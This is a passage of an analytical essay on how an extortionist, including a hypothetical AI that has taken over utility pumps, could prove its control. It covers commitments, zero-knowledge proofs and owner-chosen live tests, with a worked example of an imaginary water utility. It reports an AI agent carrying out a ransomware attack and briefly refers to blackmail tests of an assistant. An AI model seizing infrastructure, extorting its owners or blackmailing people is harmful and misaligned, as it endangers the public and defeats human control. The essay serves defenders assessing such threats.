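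Hurried repairs can also make things worse. During the attack on SiteHost, engineers tried to clear a fault on a network device. The device restarted without a valid configuration and took down an entire region for about half an hour.

In the model, slow repair means a low *s*, so the extortionist loses little by giving a demonstration. But the company may be able to remove the danger before it understands the flaw. Staff at a dam, for instance, might be able to disconnect the remote controls and operate the valve by hand without knowing how the hackers got in.

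The extortionist may also have several flaws to choose from. Suppose there are *n* ways into a system, and the company has an independent chance *s* of closing each one before the deadline. At least one remains open with probability

1 − *s*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *s* is 80%, this is 20% for one flaw, 49% for three and 67% for five. An extortionist with five flaws therefore risks much less by revealing one than an extortionist with only one. Green and Long would expect a state in this sort of position to be more willing to show what it has.

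However, the company can't tell from one demonstration how many flaws are left. An extortionist who has just used the only one can claim to have four more, just as Maze could claim to hold another 90% of Allied Universal's files. Breaking in again after the company had repaired the first flaw would be good evidence of a second, but it would give the company another flaw to repair.

Flaws are also rarely independent. A company that discovers one weak password can check all its others, and other companies can do the same when they hear about the attack. An attacker may therefore lose access to many targets after a single demonstration. Other attackers can also learn from the demonstration. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss this problem for states and call it technological diffusion.

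An attacker can avoid some of these drawbacks by being vague. Al Jundi's *Brandishing Cyberattack Capabilities*, a summary of Libicki's study, explains that a state could undermine an adversary's trust in its own data just by suggesting that an attack had corrupted it. The adversary might then have to check everything, without learning which flaw the attacker had used. The Bremanger attack may have had a similar effect on the public. Norway gets most of its electricity from hydropower, so an attack on a dam that generates no power could still make people worry about the dams that do.

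But a vague threat is also easy to fake. Someone who has never entered a company's network can claim to have altered its records, so the company should give the claim little weight unless the sender can name a record that turns out to be wrong. If the sender names one, the company can compare its data with older backups and start looking for how the intruder got in.

Defenders also withhold information. SiteHost's attackers had opened a customer account with the company, and it thought they were probably reading its incident report. It told customers that it had already made some improvements but couldn't be fully open about them. Without those details, the attackers would have to repeat the attack to find out whether it still worked.

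## How an AI holding infrastructure could prove its control

No public report describes an AI that took over infrastructure on its own and demanded something for returning it, so this scenario is hypothetical. The closest real case is JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that the security company Sysdig described in July 2026 as the first that an AI agent had planned and carried out from start to finish (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*). The agent encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote its own ransom note. But Sysdig later explained that a person had set up the operation, supplied some stolen login details and chosen the victim (Сизов, 2026, *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини*).

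Attackers also broke into a series of small American water systems in 2026, though there was no evidence that they had used AI, according to the Chinese trade site CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026). Experts disagree about how urgent the scenario is. Anthropic's chief executive has warned that AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, while some security specialists worry more about states and criminals already using AI, according to Wilson's *The AI cyber threat is already here* (2026).

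In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had no human defenders and that a setup error gave the models a head start.

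### Keys and access

An extortionist who has encrypted a company's files controls them through a private key, and can decrypt any number of test files without revealing it. The company can't switch to a different key either, because its files are already encrypted.

Someone who has taken over a water pump is in a much weaker position. Their commands reach the pump through the utility's own equipment, which the utility can inspect, repair or unplug. Each command may leave a record that helps staff find out where it came from.

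A password is a secret, like the private key, but an intruder has to enter it into the owner's system, and the owner can replace it without knowing who else has it. Western Digital's stolen signing key fell between the two because using it didn't reveal it, but the company could revoke it. The important difference is whether the owner can end the control without learning the secret. A company can do so by replacing a password or revoking a signing key, but it can't recover encrypted files without the private key if it has no other copy of them.

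An AI could encrypt a utility's records and prove with a test decryption that it could restore them. But the private key alone would not let it start or stop the pumps. For that, it would also need access to the system that controls them.

Suppose each demonstration of access gives the owner a 20% chance of finding the way in and closing it. The chance that the access survives *m* demonstrations is

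0.8<sup>*m*</sup>,

which is 80% after one, 51% after three and 33% after five. For a private key it stays at 100%.

Cryptographers have two tools that look as if they might help someone prove access without using it. In 2026, security researchers used both to warn people about flaws without explaining how to exploit them.

### Commitments

Suppose you want to prove that you can predict the winner of a football tournament without influencing anybody's bets. You could seal your prediction in an envelope and leave it with a friend until after the final. A cryptographic commitment serves the same purpose but doesn't require a friend to hold the prediction. You put a document through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code, and publish the code. When you later publish the document, anybody can put it through the same function and check that the codes match.

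This works because nobody can feasibly use the code to recover a document they couldn't have guessed, or find a second document with the same code. But someone can recover the document if there are only a few possibilities. If a utility has 40 pumps and a stranger commits to the number of one of them, the utility can compute all 40 codes and see which one matches. People who make commitments normally prevent this by adding a long random number to the document.

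When Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Describing them would have helped attackers, but readers couldn't check claims about flaws that weren't described. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore used commitments in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They published hashes of several of the flaw reports and promised to replace each hash with the report itself within 135 days of disclosing the flaw to those responsible for the software.

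Until the document is opened, the hash shows only that Anthropic had some files on that date, and according to a footnote, "they could be empty". Only opening the document can show whether there was a flaw, but that also makes the flaw public.

Anthropic has since turned this into a public ledger, which had 7,349 entries by 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry starts as just a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once it has sent its report, and the software's name and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

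The ledger also shows how a commitment can mislead. Its dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared on the page, so anyone who wants to be sure of a date needs a copy of the page saved at the time.

The other problem is selective opening. A stranger could send the utility 40 hashes, each of a document predicting the failure of a different pump, wait for a pump to break down and open only the matching document. This would look like an impressive prediction to anyone who had forgotten the other 39. Anthropic's ledger keeps withdrawn entries, marked as withdrawn, so readers can see how many commitments the company never opened. A utility should likewise count the hashes whose documents the sender never opens.

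### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The usual illustration involves a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be right only half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is

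0.5<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

Modern zero-knowledge proofs can prove statements about computer programs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two private numbers. Someone can prove that they ran it and got 5, without revealing whether they entered 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

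Google used this method in March 2026 to support a warning that future quantum computers may be able to break elliptic curve cryptography, which protects most cryptocurrencies. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) estimated that an attack would need about 20 times fewer physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, than researchers had thought. They didn't want to publish the attack method, but they also didn't want to ask people to take the estimate on trust, because unfounded claims about such attacks can damage confidence in a currency even if nobody can carry them out.

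Google's researchers therefore wrote a program that tests a secret design for the main step of the attack and measures the computing resources it needs. The program tries the design on 9,024 random inputs. The researchers proved that their design had passed without revealing it. A design that failed on 1% of inputs would have practically no chance of passing. One that failed on only 1 in 10,000 would still pass about 41% of the time, but such rare failures hardly matter for this purpose.

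About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of a fake design that appeared even more efficient, with fewer qubits and none of the most demanding operations. The company had found mistakes in Google's program that let it hide those operations from the count and use shortcuts that a real quantum computer doesn't allow. Google's original checking code accepted the forged proof, which was cryptographically indistinguishable from an honest one. Google has fixed the mistakes, which don't affect its scientific claims.

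Both proofs were mathematically valid, but they showed only that a secret input had passed a particular program's checks. People still had to trust that the program measured the right thing. Anyone who receives such a proof from an extortionist would need to examine the program before believing the claim, probably under a deadline.

Even an honest proof can also give away more than the name suggests. By June, a French researcher, André Schrottenloher, had matched Google's secret design and slightly reduced one of its costs. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that Schrottenloher had worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who had helped write the proofs, now thinks that the team should just publish openly. He gives three general reasons why secrets protected this way may not last:

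- announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem;
- it can be much easier to solve a problem when you know that a solution exists;
- the proof shows who has the secret, so others know whom to put pressure on.

The first two would help a utility. If a sender proves that they know a flaw in a certain pump controller without revealing the flaw, the controller's maker and many outside researchers still learn which product has it and have a strong reason to start looking.

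### A flaw isn't control

The same method can prove that someone knows a software flaw. The program runs a copy of the software on a secret input and reports whether the input crashes the software or lets the user do something forbidden. Researchers have studied using such proofs to convince a software maker that a flaw is real before handing over the details. Trail of Bits describes this use as still new and warns that it can't replace eventual disclosure, because defenders rely on the technical details.

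An AI can find a flaw in a system without being able to use it to take control. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, but against a test version that lacked some of the browser's other defences. It also found a flaw in software that keeps virtual machines separate, but couldn't turn it into a working attack.

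A proof that software has a flaw also stays valid whether or not the flaw affects a particular utility. Suppose someone proves that version 4 of a controller's software crashes on some secret input. The proof would still hold if the utility had moved to version 5, had never owned that controller, or had a controller that no outsider could send input to.

To prove current control, the sender has to respond to something new, such as a request the owner has just made up. This is easy if the sender holds a private key, because the owner can send a new file to decrypt or a new message to sign. A sender who has access to the owner's system instead has to respond by doing something inside it.

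| Proof | What it shows | What it doesn't show | What defenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal details | The sender, or their source, saw the information after it was created | That they can still see it, or can operate anything | Which records leaked and roughly when |
| A commitment, opened later | The sender had the document when the owner received the code | Anything at all before it is opened | Nothing at first, then the whole document |
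| A zero-knowledge proof of a flaw | The sender knows a flaw in a particular version of some software | That the owner uses that version, or that the sender can reach it | The product to examine, and perhaps the type of flaw |
| A live action chosen by the owner | Someone can operate that equipment now | Who it is, or what else they can operate | The exact time and place to look for the intruder |

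### A message to Alder Valley Water

Alder Valley Water is an imaginary utility with 40 pumps. It receives a message from a sender that claims to be an AI in control of the pumps and threatens to stop them in three days unless the company pays.

Suppose that out of 100 senders of such messages, 70 have no access, 20 can see the control system but not operate it, and 10 can operate the pumps. Before any proof, the chance that this sender can operate the pumps is 10%. The table shows how many senders in each group could provide each proof. The numbers are invented.

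| | Quote last night's alarm log | Send an unopened commitment | Prove a flaw in the controller | Start a pump the utility chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access (70) | 0 | 70 | 14 | 0 |
| Can see but not operate (20) | 20 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| Can operate the pumps (10) | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| **Chance that a sender who passes can operate the pumps** | 33% | 10% | 31% | 100% |

A sender who quotes the alarm log must have some access to the system, since an outsider couldn't guess the times of last night's alarms. But most of the senders who can quote it can view the system but not control it. The utility also learns from the quote that somebody is reading its records, much as the executive in the blackmail tests learned that the assistant had read his email.

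The commitment gives Alder Valley no evidence until the sender opens it, and the company has to decide within three days. If the sender opens it after the deadline and the document describes the pumps accurately, the company will learn that the sender knew more than the threat had suggested.

The flaw proof gives almost the same result as the log, but for a different reason. Some outsiders can pass because they study controllers, even though they have never touched Alder Valley's network. Two of the senders who can operate the pumps fail because they got in with a stolen password and don't know any flaws. If AI makes flaws easier to find, more outsiders will be able to pass, and the utility will learn less from this proof.

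Only the last test separates senders who can operate the pumps from those who can't. The engineers might choose a spare pump, close it off from the pipes so starting it can't affect anyone's water, and ask the sender to start it between 2:05 and 2:10 that afternoon. Because they choose the pump and the time at the last moment, the sender can't use an old recording or take credit for an accident.

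Changing an unused number on a display would be even safer than starting the pump, but it wouldn't show that the sender could start anything. Using the main pumping station would be the most convincing choice and the most dangerous. Alder Valley might also ask the sender to hand back the main station for an hour. That would be as useful to Alder Valley as the 6 gigabytes of test files would have been to Royal Mail, so a sender who understood this would refuse.

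A successful test still doesn't show that the sender is an AI. An employee with a grudge could start the pump, or a criminal using an AI for the technical work. Speed would be weak evidence. JadePuffer's agent corrected a failed login in 31 seconds, which suggests that software was doing the work, but a person had chosen the target.

The test also helps the engineers. They know exactly when the command will arrive and which pump will receive it, so they can record everything that reaches that pump's controller. Suppose that this gives them a 60% chance of closing the way in before the deadline, compared with 20% if they have only the quoted alarm log. The chance that the sender can still stop the pumps on the third day is

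0.33 × 0.8 ≈ 27%

after the log and

1 × 0.4 = 40%

after the test. The test leaves Alder Valley with more to fear, although it has also taught the company more. With better monitoring, the result changes. If the engineers had an 80% chance of closing the way in after the test, only a 20% risk would remain, less than after the log.

If the sender had encrypted the customer database instead, a test decryption wouldn't have helped the engineers in this way. They could have restored the database from a backup with or without the test.

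### Claims of further access

Suppose the sender starts the spare pump, and the engineers trace the command to an old maintenance connection and remove it. The sender replies that it has four other ways in. As with any demonstration attack, it could prove this only by exposing another of them.

Cryptography doesn't help much here. The sender could commit to a description of the other four, but until it opens the commitment, the document might be blank. It could prove that it knows four more flaws in the controller, but the engineers wouldn't know whether it could reach those flaws now that the maintenance connection is gone.

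A similar claim about keys is much easier to check. If an extortionist claims to have separate keys for five servers, the victim can send one encrypted file from each. Decrypting all five correctly would prove the claim without revealing any of the keys.

The claim of further access also creates a problem for the sender, because the more convincing it is, the clearer it becomes that paying won't make the system safe. A victim who pays for a private key receives something they can use, but Alder Valley would be paying only for a promise not to use the other four ways in. Any that exist will remain after the payment, and the company will have to find them or rebuild the control system. A sender can't prove that it has given up all its access, just as an extortionist can't prove that no copy of stolen data remains.

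At best, then, payment protects the utility while it repairs or rebuilds the system. Let *a* be the chance that the sender will otherwise stop the pumps, *d* the cost of each day without them, and *T* the number of days until the system is safe. Even if payment were certain to work, Alder Valley should pay at most

*adT*.

Suppose *a* is 30% and each day would cost $200,000. If rebuilding takes ten days, the limit is $600,000. If spare controllers and tested copies of their settings let the company finish in two days, the limit falls to $120,000, even though the company knows no more about the sender.

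A claim to control many utilities is easier to test than a claim to have several ways into one. If an AI claims to control 500 utilities, a national agency could pick three at random and ask for a harmless action at each. As with the three random files in the Oracle campaign, an AI that controlled only 50 would pass about one time in a thousand. A single action at a utility the AI chose, as at Bremanger, would be almost no evidence that it controlled the other 499.

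The three tests might also reveal a flaw that all 500 utilities share, but the others might not be able to fix it in time. By early November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, and the maintainers faced no extortionist's deadline, but they had received a description of each flaw rather than just a demonstration. In the American water attacks, CBINEWS reports, the attackers exploited controller weaknesses that had been known for years. Many of the controllers were connected to the internet with default or weak passwords.

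### Owners who can't disconnect

All this assumes the owner can act on what it learns. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that many operators of essential services are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can cause interruptions they can't tolerate. Industrial equipment can also react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt it.

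For such an owner, access can work almost like a private key, because the sender can demonstrate it without losing it. Suppose Alder Valley knows exactly which connection the sender is using, but its staff need the same connection to control the chlorine in the water. Unplugging it may cause the harm they are trying to prevent, so the sender can demonstrate its control every day and the engineers can't safely stop it.

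The similarity is limited because people at Alder Valley can make unplugging a connection less disruptive, but they can't shorten the time it would take to break good encryption. They might bring in enough trained people to measure and add the chlorine by hand, or install a separate controller for that one task. If they can run the plant by hand for 12 hours and replacing the connection takes 8, they can end the sender's control that day. If they can manage only 4 hours, they first need either enough staff for four more hours or a faster replacement.

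A live test is also riskier here. Starting a spare pump is harmless only if nothing else depends on it, and on an old system the engineers may not be sure of that. They may do better to refuse the demonstration, treat the quoted alarm log as sufficient reason to act, and start preparing to run the plant by hand. They would know less about the sender, but they would need most of the same preparations for any kind of sender.
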